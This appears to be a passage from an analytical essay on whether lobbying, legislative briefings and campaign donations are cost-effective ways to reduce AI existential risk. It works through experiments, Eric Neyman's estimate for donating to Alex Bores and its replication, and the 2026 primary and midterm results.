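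Kalla and Broockman say that their results reveal little about legislative outcomes. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several were from offices that had never answered the request. The donor label's effect on votes is its effect on access multiplied by the meeting's effect on the legislator's vote. If a senior meeting had a 5% chance of winning a vote, the label would gain about one vote for every 150 offices approached.

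The experiment also varied whether people were identified as donors, not whether they donated. An AI group needs at least one donor to use this method, but if it already has some among its members, it can mention them without spending anything, and one more donation would add little.

### What a briefing achieves

The 5% itself looks optimistic for an outside advocate. Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In the first, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and explained four veterans' bills to each. They cosponsored the bills at a rate 1.2 percentage points lower than legislators he didn't brief, with a standard error of 2.1. The 95% confidence interval, about −5 to +3 points, excludes a five-point gain.

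The other three experiments are weaker evidence. We can't learn much from them about a serious lobbying effort, because the messages were easy to ignore and legislators hardly ever did what they were asked. A college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent legislators short research notes on higher-education funding, mostly by email, and asked them to tweet their support. Fewer than 4% did so in any group, and in the last experiment nobody did.

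In the veterans experiment, a legislative staffer gave the same briefings to other legislators, and their cosponsorship rose by 4.0 points. The raw gain was over 10 points, but the staffer happened to get two popular bills unusually often. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists. The 4.0-point estimate is too uncertain to support this alone, because its standard error is 3.1 and the gap between the staffer and the advocate could also be chance. An experiment Zelizer ran a year earlier makes the conclusion more plausible, since the same staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

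For the graduate choosing between outside advocacy and a job advising legislators, this is modest evidence in favour of the job. It doesn't show that a new adviser would do better than whoever would otherwise have been hired, or that more patient lobbying would fail. The advocate met each legislator once about bills that were already written, whereas lobbyists say most of their influence comes from long relationships. In another experiment that Camp and colleagues describe, lobbying of legislators' staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building.

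### What a lobbying budget buys

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) estimates how much lobbying changes the chance that a policy already introduced in Congress becomes law. The data cover 538 federal energy policies from 2007 and 2008. About 72% never reached the floor of either chamber, and 45 became law.

Kang tracks policies rather than bills, because a policy that fails in one bill can pass in another. An extension of the solar tax credit failed in an energy bill, then passed in the financial industry bailout. A study of the energy bill alone would have recorded a defeat for the solar lobby. The same can happen with AI provisions, so a group whose bill dies in committee may not have failed.

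Lobbyists in the United States report how much they spend in total, but not how much goes to each policy. Kang estimates the spending on each policy with a model in which coalitions of energy companies compete, each spending until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of expected benefit. The results therefore depend on the assumption that the companies judge their own influence well.

In this model, lobbying changes the average policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points. A group with no opponents would have to spend $3 million or more to raise that chance by 1.2 points, and opposing lobbies cancel about 20% of each other's direct effects. The average return on lobbying spending is still 137 to 152 percent, because the average policy is worth more than $500 million to a group. For example, a 1.2-point increase in the chance of enacting a $500 million policy is worth $6 million,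 twice the $3 million spent on lobbying.

A donor can use the same arithmetic. At $3 million for 1.2 points, lobbying for an AI law matches the donor's best alternative if the law would do as much good as $250 million spent on that alternative. Someone who thinks a good federal law would measurably reduce existential risk might value it far above that. But the price is based on established energy lobbies, and a new AI group could easily pay more for the same influence.

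Kang's figure is $2.5 million per percentage point, more than four times the $580,000 from the messaging model. Most of the difference arises because the messaging model assumes that the bill gets a vote, and only 28% of the energy policies reached the floor. Dividing $580,000 by 0.28 gives about $2.1 million per percentage point of enactment probability. The close match is partly luck, given how rough both numbers are, but it suggests that letters to Congress are less cost-effective than they first appear.

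The study leaves out some kinds of influence. In a shorter article on the same research, Kang notes that the mere presence of powerful groups may keep some policies off the agenda, and that the study doesn't measure how lobbying shapes a bill's contents.

Estimated effects on individual bills can be larger. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports an estimate that lobbying cut the Waxman-Markey climate bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. This is the combined effect of all lobbying on a bill that could have gone either way, while Kang's average includes hundreds of policies that were never close. The climate study also found that companies expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain. If that holds for AI, developers who face new costs would probably win back more than 20% of what safety groups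 gain.

Money may matter most in contested votes. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* (2019) uses two decades of votes to link narrowly passed House bills to well-timed campaign contributions, and infers that moneyed interests have remarkably effective control over such bills. Leaders avoid scheduling votes they expect to lose, which could also explain a surplus of narrow wins, but this doesn't obviously explain the timing of the donations. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), which covers votes on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade, finds only modest effects. It uses contributions to stand in for lobbying contacts, so it may miss groups that lobby without donating.

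### What campaign money buys

A donor can also try to change who sits in the legislature. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled the experiments and comparable studies in which campaigns tried to persuade American voters through mail, calls, visits or advertising. The effects below are changes in support among the voters a campaign reached. The last column assumes, for illustration, that reaching one voter costs $2.

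| Type of election | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Cost per extra vote at $2 per voter reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 | about $1,540 |
| Primary | 4.51 points | −1.40 to 10.42 | about $44 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 points | 1.44 to 5.03 | about $62 |

Campaign persuasion has almost no effect in general elections. Kalla and Broockman added nine studies of their own, most of them experiments with door-to-door canvassers, and again found an average effect of zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months ahead, but the effect had faded by election day. They think this is probably because most voters follow their party once they know which candidate belongs to it. The main exceptions were campaigns that opposed candidates with unusually unpopular positions and worked hard to find persuadable voters.

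Primaries matter more to an AI donor, because voters can't use party to choose between the candidates. But Kalla and Broockman's average effect in primaries, 4.51 points, is much less certain than it looks. They call it significant, but its confidence interval includes zero. The average also depends heavily on three very large and imprecise estimates from one study, including a gain of 42 points when the candidate came to the door. The two precise estimates are 0.4 points for recorded calls and 1.4 points for a mailing. At 1.4 points and $2 per voter, an extra vote costs about $143.

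That almost exactly matches the best-known published price, but only because of the invented $2. In *Votes or money*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) estimate that an additional vote costs a politician $145 on average. The estimate comes from a model, not an experiment. The model treats a donation as the result of bargaining between a politician and an interest group, which can offer money or its members' votes. As a group's share of a district's voters grows, its donations first rise and then fall, because votes start to replace money. Bombardini and Trebbi infer the price of a vote from this exchange, so it depends on the bargaining model being right. In a 2007 version of the paper, the price ranged from $100 to $400 depending on the district. One published calculation assumes $300 per vote for a 2026 New York primary, which is within that range, but Bombardini and Trebbi studied donations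 to members of Congress, not primary campaigns.

Mailing experiments by the political scientist Alan Gerber give a lower price in one case. J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that a challenger's margin grew by one vote for every 12 households that received the campaign's mail. If mailing a household cost $5 in total (an invented figure), each vote of margin would cost $60. This isn't quite the same unit as Bombardini and Trebbi's, because a voter who switches from one candidate to the other moves the margin by two votes.

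Gerber, in *Does campaign spending work*, found that incumbents' campaigns did not raise their vote share. He argues that an incumbent who cares only about winning, not the margin, will spend money as insurance even when it gains very few votes. The average return on a safe incumbent's spending is therefore a poor guide to what a challenger in a close race would get. The challenger's result also calls for some caution, because the 2017 meta-analysis includes Gerber's experiments, and of his five mailings there, only the one in a primary had an effect clearly different from zero.

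### The Flynn campaign

The price of a vote can't stay constant as spending grows, and an early attempt to elect a candidate concerned about existential risk shows why. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon, with pandemic prevention as his main issue. A political action committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, behind Andrea Salinas with about 37%.

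At $145 per vote, $10 million would buy about 69,000 votes, which is close to the total cast in the primary. Flynn received roughly 13,000. Even if the spending produced all of them, each cost more than $750. The first few hundred thousand dollars may have been much better value, since hardly anyone in the district had heard of Flynn. Later advertisements reached people who had already seen several, and his opponents used the spending against him, so the δ of another advertisement may have been negative for some voters.

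Flynn's loss counts against any forecast that assumed a low cost per vote and so expected $10 million to win the race. It doesn't prove the spending was a mistake, since nobody knows how Flynn would have done with $1 million of support or none.

### The RAISE Act and other AI cases

The same uncertainty affects AI campaigns that succeeded. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It passed the state Assembly by 119 votes to 22 and the Senate by 58 to 1 in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments. One more last-minute supporter would have changed practically nothing, as with the House vote on chip exports.

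If any single action was decisive, it probably came earlier, when the leaders decided whether the bill would get a vote. Supporters of Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly, say he used political capital to get it that vote, meaning that he used up favours or gave up other priorities. The claim is plausible and fits the threshold model, but it is unproven. It comes from people who want him to succeed, and the voting record can't confirm it because a roll call doesn't include the bargaining. The best independent support would be an account from someone in the leadership, or from an opponent of the bill, of what Bores asked for and what he gave in return.

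Groups that brief legislators on AI also report their own results. ControlAI, a London campaign group, says it briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025 it listed more than 100 as supporters of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Anyone can check whether a politician signed a public statement, but it is much harder to find out whether the politician would have taken the same position without the briefing, or whether the signature made a law any more likely.

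A count of supporters can mislead, as the veterans experiment shows. The advocate was assigned 96 combinations of a legislator and a bill, and 13 of them ended in cosponsorship. Without a comparison group, he could honestly have reported 13 cosponsorships after his briefings. But 16.3% of the combinations with no briefing also ended in cosponsorship, and at that rate he would have had about 16 without briefing anyone. AI groups have no such comparison. New York passed the RAISE Act once, with Bores as its sponsor, so we can't observe what would have happened without him.

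### Learning from a single case

Historians and detectives also study events that happened only once. Social scientists use a more formal version of their method, called process tracing. The investigator writes down what each explanation predicts about documents, dates and private conversations, then looks for evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

Suppose an investigator gives a 30% chance to the claim that the RAISE Act would have died without its sponsor's efforts. A press release thanking him might be only 1.2 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, so it would raise the 30% to just 34%. An email from the leadership, written before he intervened and saying that the bill wouldn't get a vote that year, might be ten times as likely if the claim were true, and would raise the 30% to 81%. These numbers are invented, but they show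 why thanks and credit from allies are weak evidence. The email's timing also matters, because an explanation written after a victory can fit almost any set of facts.

An investigation can show that one sponsor was decisive on one bill, but ΔP for a donor's next donation depends on how often such efforts fail, and few people investigate the failures. Tracing every AI bill in a session, including those that never got a hearing, would give a fairer picture.

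Natural experiments come closer to having a control group, because something other than the campaign, often a rule or a lottery, decides who is affected. For example, the British House of Commons draws the names of 20 backbench MPs by lot in each session and gives them priority to introduce bills. A researcher could compare MPs who care about AI and won a place with similar MPs who entered and lost, to see how much winning adds to the attention an issue gets. A fellowship that chose between equally good applicants by lottery would give similar evidence about the effect of training policy staff.

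Advocacy groups could also create the comparison themselves by choosing at random whom to brief. A group with time to brief 100 of 200 legislators could pick them at random and later count the public statements made by each half. It would have somewhat less choice over its targets, but it could still brief the most important ones and randomise the rest, as Camp and colleagues did when they left party leaders out of the draw.

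Legislatures are so small that the effect of a briefing is hard to measure. If 16% of legislators would support a bill anyway and a briefing raised that to 20%, a study would need about 1,400 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but Congress has only 535 members. With 100 in each group, a study could reliably detect only an effect of about 15 points or more, so a null result would not rule out that the briefing was well worth its cost. Several organizations would have to pool their results over many bills and several years to tell whether a briefing is useful.

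## What does a complete calculation look like?

Donors have more data for estimating the effect of an election donation than the effect of a briefing, because past races show turnout and the usual margin between the leading candidates. In October 2025 the researcher Eric Neyman used this kind of evidence to estimate what a donation to one congressional campaign would achieve. He estimated how many votes the money would add, how much those votes would raise the chance of winning, and how much a win would change existential risk. The race is now over, so anyone can compare some of his assumptions with what happened.

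The candidate was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. He was running in New York's 12th congressional district, a part of Manhattan so heavily Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary takes the seat. Neyman gave him about a 20% chance of winning. The favourite, at 50 to 60%, was Micah Lasher, a state legislator who had worked for the governor and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Neyman still called the campaign one of the best donation opportunities he had ever seen, and planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000.

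### The chance of a narrow loss

A donation changes the result only if Bores would otherwise have lost by fewer votes than the money brings in. Neyman estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. In the threshold model, this makes f(0) about 1 in 62,500 per vote.

He got there in two stages. The first was a rough model in which the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so it has a 1 in 30 chance of being under one point. With three main candidates, Bores has a two-thirds chance of being in the top two, and then an even chance of being the one who just loses:

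1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%

Recent primaries in the district drew about 90,000 votes, so 1,000 votes is about 1.1 points. Adjusting for that gives 1.2%.

The 1.6% comes from a second model in Neyman's appendix. He guessed that Lasher would get 35% of the vote on average, Bores 25%, the city council member Erik Bottcher 15%, and everyone else 25%. He then drew many random sets of vote shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that add up to 100%. His parameters were 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which give Bores's share a standard deviation of about 13 points. Bores lost by less than one point in 1.45% of the draws, which becomes 1.6% for 1,000 votes. The rough model would make the final cost about 30% higher, which is a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

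### From dollars to the chance of winning

Neyman assumed that another $300 of advertising would gain Bores one vote. He started from $100 per vote in an ordinary primary, a figure he based on numbers that experts mention casually and his own sense of what campaigns spend. He tripled it because the district is one of the richest in the country, so he expected a well-funded race, and because television time in New York is expensive.

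Besides paying for advertising, early donations can help a candidate win endorsements, because politicians and unions prefer to endorse candidates who look able to win. A large early total can also keep rivals out of the race. Political operatives told Neyman that early money is worth two to four times as much as late money. Because operatives have an incentive to hurry donors along, he used the low end and counted money given in 2025 as worth twice as much as money given in 2026. He used 2.5 for launch day because the campaign would announce its first-day total. Bottcher had raised $683,000 on his first day, and Neyman expected Bores to be taken more seriously if he beat that.

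The last input is a 10% discount for provoking the other side. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with a candidate. It opposes strict AI regulation, and Neyman expected it to attack Bores. Suppose Bores raised an extra $1 million. Neyman saw an 80% chance that the group would have entered the race anyway and would now spend $300,000 more. He added a 5% chance that the extra money would draw it in when it would otherwise have stayed out, at a cost of $2 million. He also counted a super PAC's dollar as a quarter as effective as an early donation:

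(0.80 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $2,000,000) / 4 = $85,000

This is 8.5% of the million, which he rounded up to 10%. The whole election side then fits in a short table.

| Step | Launch day | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 votes at $300 each | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost per percentage point, if 1,000 votes add 1.6 points | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| After dividing by 2.5 or 2 for early money | $75,000 | $93,750 |
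| After the 10% discount | $83,000 | $104,000 |
| Neyman's rounded figure | $85,000 | $105,000 |

The appendix contains a small error, though Neyman's final figures are right. It says to divide $210,000 by the multipliers, but that figure already includes the discount, and his intermediate results only follow from $190,000.

At $85,000 per percentage point, a $7,000 donation on launch day would raise Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,200. Half of the $7,000 is legally for the general election, and the donor gets that half back if the candidate loses the primary. Neyman estimated an 80% chance of this, so the second $3,500 had an expected cost of $700. That half could still help signal the campaign's strength, and he estimated that such signaling made up 50 to 60% of a donation's value. Per dollar of expected cost, the second half was therefore two and a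 half to three times as effective as the first.

### A replication

Michael Dickens rebuilt this part of the calculation in Squiggle, a programming language for working with uncertain numbers. He thought Neyman's structure was reasonable, but mainly objected that nearly all the inputs were single numbers. He gave most of them a range, using his own judgment of how uncertain each one was.

For donations made in 2025 after launch day, Dickens got a 50% interval of $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point. Neyman's interval, adjusted to the same period, was about $49,000 to $210,000. The middle of Dickens's range (on a logarithmic scale) is about $117,000, close to the middle of Neyman's, so they mostly disagreed about how confident to be.

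Nearly all of the width comes from the cost per vote. After 15 minutes of searching the literature, Dickens found $300 plausible, but the top of his 50% interval was ten times the bottom. He thought another five to ten hours of research on that number would improve the estimate more than anything else. Turnout mattered less, although it rose from 17,000 in 2016 to 45,000 in 2018 and he couldn't explain why. He also suspected that the 10% discount was too low, but had no evidence for a better figure.

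A wide range for the cost per vote doesn't by itself make a donation less attractive. Suppose a vote is equally likely to cost $100, $300 or $900. Then $900 buys nine votes, three votes or one, for an average of 4.3 votes, or about $208 per vote. The average cost is below $300 because the $100 case adds more votes than the $900 case takes away. This only helps if the low cost is realistic, and a donor who picked one campaign out of many because it looked cheap has reason to doubt that it is.

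### What a seat in Congress would be worth

Neyman estimated that electing Bores would lower existential risk by about 1 in 5,000, or 2 basis points:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%

- The 5% is the difference in existential risk between a future in which the US government's decisions about AI are generally wise and one in which they are generally unwise.
- The 10% is the share of the government's importance that belongs to Congress. Neyman thinks that the executive branch matters more.
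- The 2% is how much better Bores would make Congress on AI.
- The final 2 doubles the result, because Neyman expected about half of Bores's impact to come from outside Congress, for instance as a cabinet secretary.

All four are guesses. Turnout and past margins provide some evidence for the election side, but nobody has measured anything like the 2%. An equal share of Congress would be 1 in 535, or 0.19%, so Neyman credited Bores with more than ten times the influence of an average member. He did so because Bores might be the only member to make AI safety his first priority. Such a member could plausibly get $1 billion for safety research into a $7 trillion budget, improve the details of other people's AI bills, or sponsor a major law if the politics changed. Specialists often do have unusual influence on subjects few colleagues follow, but Bores would have been a newcomer in a chamber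 of 435.

The doubling is harder to defend. Neyman gave Bores, if elected, a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of joining the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president. If the doubling comes entirely from higher office, a roughly 10% chance of reaching one of those offices has to lower existential risk by 1 basis point. Reaching one would then have to lower it by 10 basis points on average, ten times as much as his work in Congress.

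The effect could also be negative. One reader objected that Bores had called the pro-safety position the pro-innovation one and seemed to favour racing to build AI. If the best hope is a ban on frontier development, an average Democrat with no firm views might accept one more readily than Bores would. Another reader replied that safety rules can serve innovation, because a major disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power. Bores could do harm in the way the first reader described, but only if a ban is achievable, and politicians often praise innovation regardless of how they later vote.

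Dividing the cost by the value gives the price of a basis point. At $85,000 per percentage point, 100 points would notionally cost $8.5 million. Getting 2 basis points for that amount works out to $4.25 million per basis point, or $5.25 million for donations later in 2025. The multiplication only converts the value of the first few dollars into convenient units, and Neyman doesn't claim that $8.5 million would guarantee a win.

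A donation can also hurt the donor's chances of getting a government job. American political donations are public, and Neyman feared that some administrations would refuse to hire people who had given to Democrats. He estimated a 10% chance that a donation would lose a technical researcher a government job they would otherwise have got, and 20% for a policy researcher. Let p be the chance that the donor will want such a job, and r the good they would do in it as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. He advised technical researchers to give if p × r was below 2%, and policy researchers if it was below 1%. For a policy researcher with a 40% chance of applying and an r of 3%, p × r is 1.2%, so by this rule they should not give.

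### How low is $4.25 million per basis point?

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a study commissioned by the charity adviser SoGive, proposes three bars for comparing such prices.

The most demanding threshold assumes that existential risk funders could together eliminate the risk by spending all their money. The study puts that money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%. For example, if they spent $9 billion to eliminate an 18% risk, each basis point of reduction would cost $5 million. The full model gives an average of $5.4 million, and the study recommends that funders enthusiastically support anything that costs less per basis point.

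The second bar is the cost of reducing risk through technical AI safety research, such as by paying talented PhD students. It is the community's total cost so far divided by the risk it has averted, for which the study's guess is between 0.01% and 2%. The loosest bar is based on a hypothetical in which humanity mobilises up to 100 million people for decades to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. A project that isn't more cost-effective than that is probably very wasteful.

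| | Cost per basis point | Compared with $4.25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious bar, median | $4.2 million | about the same |
| Ambitious bar, mean | $5.4 million | 1.3 times |
| Technical safety research, median | $26.7 million | 6 times |
| Maximum, median | $3.2 billion | about 740 times |

Neyman's price was around the ambitious bar and about a sixth of the median for technical research. Combining Dickens's range for the election side with the same 2 basis points gives a price of $1.8 million to $19 million. Even the top of that range is below the technical median, but the range leaves out the uncertainty about the 2 basis points. The donation would be only as cost-effective as the median technical research if electing Bores were worth a third of a basis point, which is easy to believe.

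The comparison with technical research also depends on which average one takes. If one averages the basis points per million dollars in the study's model, technical research costs about $7.4 million per basis point. This average is much better than the median because there is a small chance that the field averts a great deal of risk. A donor who maximises expected value should care about this average, but would then have to use the same kind of average for Bores.

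Older funding thresholds were much looser. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists one researcher's 2021 answer of $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about existing grants, and $20 billion from Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra was answering a different question, namely when work on existential risk beats work on global health. Someone choosing between two ways to reduce existential risk needs to know what the money would buy elsewhere. The list also appears to contain an arithmetical mistake. It takes an illustration by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction, and converts it to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. Since 0.6% is 60 basis points, the price should be $133 million to $333 million.

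In December 2025 Neyman claimed that giving to Bores that month was about 25 times as effective as giving to standard AI safety charities, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. If Bores costs $5.25 million per basis point, the charities cost about $130 million per basis point, which is near the bottom of the 2021 range but five times the technical median in the table. The claim therefore depends as much on a low estimate of what the charities achieve as on the estimate for Bores. It also partly reflects Neyman's view that competent, honest politicians would improve the future even if humans kept control of AI. He guessed a factor of 10 for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover.

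Whichever factor is right, subtracting the value of the best alternative changes the result little. If the alternative costs $26.7 million per basis point, the subtraction removes about 16% of the value of a launch-day donation. Neyman rounded the alternative's value to zero.

### The April 2026 revision

Six months later, Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30% and lowered his estimate of a donation's effect by more than two thirds. He now thought $3,500 would bring in about five votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points.

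| | Later in 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one extra vote | $300 | $700 |
| Chance that 1,000 extra votes decide the race | 1.6% | about 2% |
| Multiplier for early money | 2 | 1 |
| Cost per percentage point | $105,000 | nearly $350,000 |

Votes had become more expensive. Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending much more, so another advertisement achieved less. The multiplier no longer applied because no campaign would publish another fundraising report before the primary. The only change in the donor's favour was that the race looked closer. Neyman had originally allowed for a runaway winner, which looked less likely by April. The 2% follows from his other two figures, though he didn't publish it himself.

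If a win is still worth the original 2 basis points, the new price is about $17 million per basis point. That falls short of the ambitious bar but is still better than the technical median. Neyman thought a win had become more valuable since then, and he still ranked the campaign above every other available donation for making AI go well.

For some supporters, volunteering was now more useful than donating. Neyman guessed that canvassing or phoning strangers gained one vote every five to ten hours, which at $700 a vote is worth $70 to $140 an hour. Talking to acquaintances in the district might gain a vote an hour.

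### The primary of 23 June 2026

Bores lost, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39% when 87% of the votes had been counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. At a turnout of 90,000, that four-point gap would be 3,600 votes, and a race this prominent may well have drawn more voters.

City & State (2026) called it the city's most expensive primary of the year because super PACs had spent tens of millions on it. By Transformer's count, groups in favour of AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting Bores. Over $13 million of that came from a PAC in the Public First network, which Anthropic indirectly funds, $3.3 million from a group backed by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism. After the November elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After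 $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Public First's share at $15 million, which would bring the total to about $21 million. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting Lasher.

Bores's loss is almost no evidence against Neyman's 1.6% estimate of the chance that he would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. Neyman's model gave a 98.4% chance that this would not happen, and a critic who put the chance of such a narrow loss at only 0.2% would have given 99.8%, so the result favours the critic by a factor of 1.01. The result is slightly stronger evidence about Bores's chance of winning. Neyman gave him a 20% chance, and so an 80% chance of losing. Someone who gave him a 5% chance of winning put the chance of losing at 95%, which is 1.19 times as high. A reader who had thought the two equally credible should now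 favour the pessimist by 54 to 46.

The margin mildly supports Neyman's estimate. His rough model allowed for margins of up to 30 points, with a 13% chance of four points or less. The race ended closer than he had reason to expect, and there is no sign that he exaggerated the chance of a tight finish.

His price per vote fares worse, because it can't have held across $19 million of spending. At $300 a vote, that money would have brought in about 63,000 votes. If turnout was 90,000, Bores received about 31,500, and some of those people would have supported him without seeing any advertisements. Neyman did regard super PAC money as less effective, but even at $600 a vote, the super PACs would account for all of Bores's votes. Neyman never claimed that the rate would hold at that scale, since his estimate was for roughly the campaign's three-millionth dollar.

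However, an early donor's money went into the same race as the later millions, so the part that paid for advertising should be valued by what advertising achieved by the end. For a donor on launch day who knew that votes would cost $700, the price per percentage point rises from about $85,000 to $108,000 if the signalling was worth as much as Neyman thought and only the advertising lost value. If the signalling lost value in proportion to the advertising, the price rises to $194,000.

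We can't tell from the result what a vote cost. About $19 million went to supporting Bores and at least $18 million to attacking him or helping Lasher, so the result could have been the same whether the spending had small effects or large ones that cancelled out. At $700 a vote, another $2.5 million would have closed a gap of 3,600 votes. That price seems optimistic, because most voters must already have seen many advertisements for both candidates.

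Neyman also underestimated the opposition's spending. He allowed for about $2 million if Leading the Future entered, but it spent about $8 million. Using $8 million in his formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the discount from 8.5% to 16%. This would add only a few thousand dollars to the cost per point, because he thought a donor's money was unlikely to be what drew the group in.

His formula left out how Bores's side would react. According to Transformer, Leading the Future's attacks created a backlash that helped the safety groups raise their $19 million. If a donation made an attack more likely, it may also have made this response more likely, so the 10% discount could even have the wrong sign. One race isn't enough evidence to tell whether it does, and the backlash might be much weaker next time, once such attacks are no longer news.

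We can learn little about signalling here. Early fundraising didn't win over the two most important figures, Nadler and the governor, Kathy Hochul. Both endorsed Lasher, but both had employed him, and Neyman had expected Nadler to endorse him. A fair test would check whether unions and local politicians with no such tie waited to see the fundraising totals before they chose.

### Why the rise in Bores's odds isn't the effect of a donation

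On Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% on the day before the primary. Neyman thought that the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him national press coverage, and Transformer also describes plenty of positive coverage. But the fight over AI did not necessarily cause the whole 21-point rise.

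But the two prices estimate P at different times, while ΔP is the difference in P between two worlds at the same time. Over those seven months, the safety groups spent their $19 million, and Bores campaigned and gave interviews. An April poll had him nine points behind, but polls in May put the candidates within four points of each other, with Bores ahead in some. Nobody knows what his odds would have been in June if Leading the Future had stayed out of the race.

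Even if the attacks caused the whole rise, a donor couldn't buy that effect, because it came from an opponent's campaign. Dividing $19 million by 21 points gives about $900,000 per point, which doesn't measure what a donation would achieve. It attributes every other change in the race to the money, and it averages the effect of the first dollar with that of the last. Much of the spending also came near the end, when most of the rise may already have happened. A donor can learn little about a donation's effect from the odds. In Neyman's April estimate, Bores's chance had risen by half, while each dollar had less than a third of its earlier effect.

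### What the defeat cost

The two sides were also fighting over what other politicians would learn from the result. In April Neyman described Leading the Future's aim as making an example of Bores. Bores was the underdog, so the group could probably take credit for his defeat even if it hadn't caused it, and other legislators would then avoid AI safety. On this view, much of a win's value came from other politicians seeing who won, so a one-point win was worth far more than a one-point loss.

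Events since June suggest that the damage was smaller than Neyman feared. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either side's AI companies. His programme included a national moratorium on new data centres and limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance. He may do little about catastrophic risks, but the value of electing Bores is only the difference between what Bores and Lasher would do in office. If Lasher does a quarter of what Neyman expected from Bores, the 2 basis points fall to 1.5 and the launch-day price rises to $5.7 million.

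Leading the Future also lost funding as a result of its success. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the group after the race, under pressure from his company's employees. The donation was about three times what the group had spent against Bores.

### The November 2026 elections

Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit counted. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without help. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

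Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future had put $4.8 million into her race in the final weeks. Democrats did well across the country that night, so her defeat can't show that the money was useless or backfired. The money may have narrowed a loss that would have happened anyway.

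Both networks concentrated on primaries, which fits the evidence that persuasion works better when voters can't choose by party. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. But winning a primary doesn't guarantee winning the seat. Leading the Future spent six figures on advertising for Laurie Buckhout in a North Carolina primary, and Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* counted her victory among the group's early successes. She lost in November, despite at least another $500,000 from the group's Republican arm.

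Winning the seat doesn't guarantee the policy either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of the state AI regulations that its funders oppose. A donor who expects a politician to be worth 2 basis points needs to allow for the chance that the politician won't support the policy the donor wants. This risk was presumably smaller with Bores, who had already passed an AI law.

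The closest comparison with Bores is Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote that state's main AI safety laws and ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. He announced his campaign two days after Bores, and Neyman rated a donation to him on his launch day as about 75% as good as one to Bores, mainly because Pelosi hadn't yet said whether she would retire. She did retire, and later endorsed Wiener's opponent, Connie Chan. *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Chan conceded the day after the election. Wiener led by 55% to 44% with a little over half the vote counted, according to *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026).

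Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The lead was about 11 points, so no ordinary donor's $7,000 decided that election, and no ordinary donor's $7,000 would have saved Bores either. Wiener's donors got the congressman they wanted, but that doesn't make their donations better bets than those to Bores. Judging either gift requires asking what a donor could have known in October 2025 about how close the race would be and what a vote would cost.

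## Can forecasts of what governments will do guide the choice?

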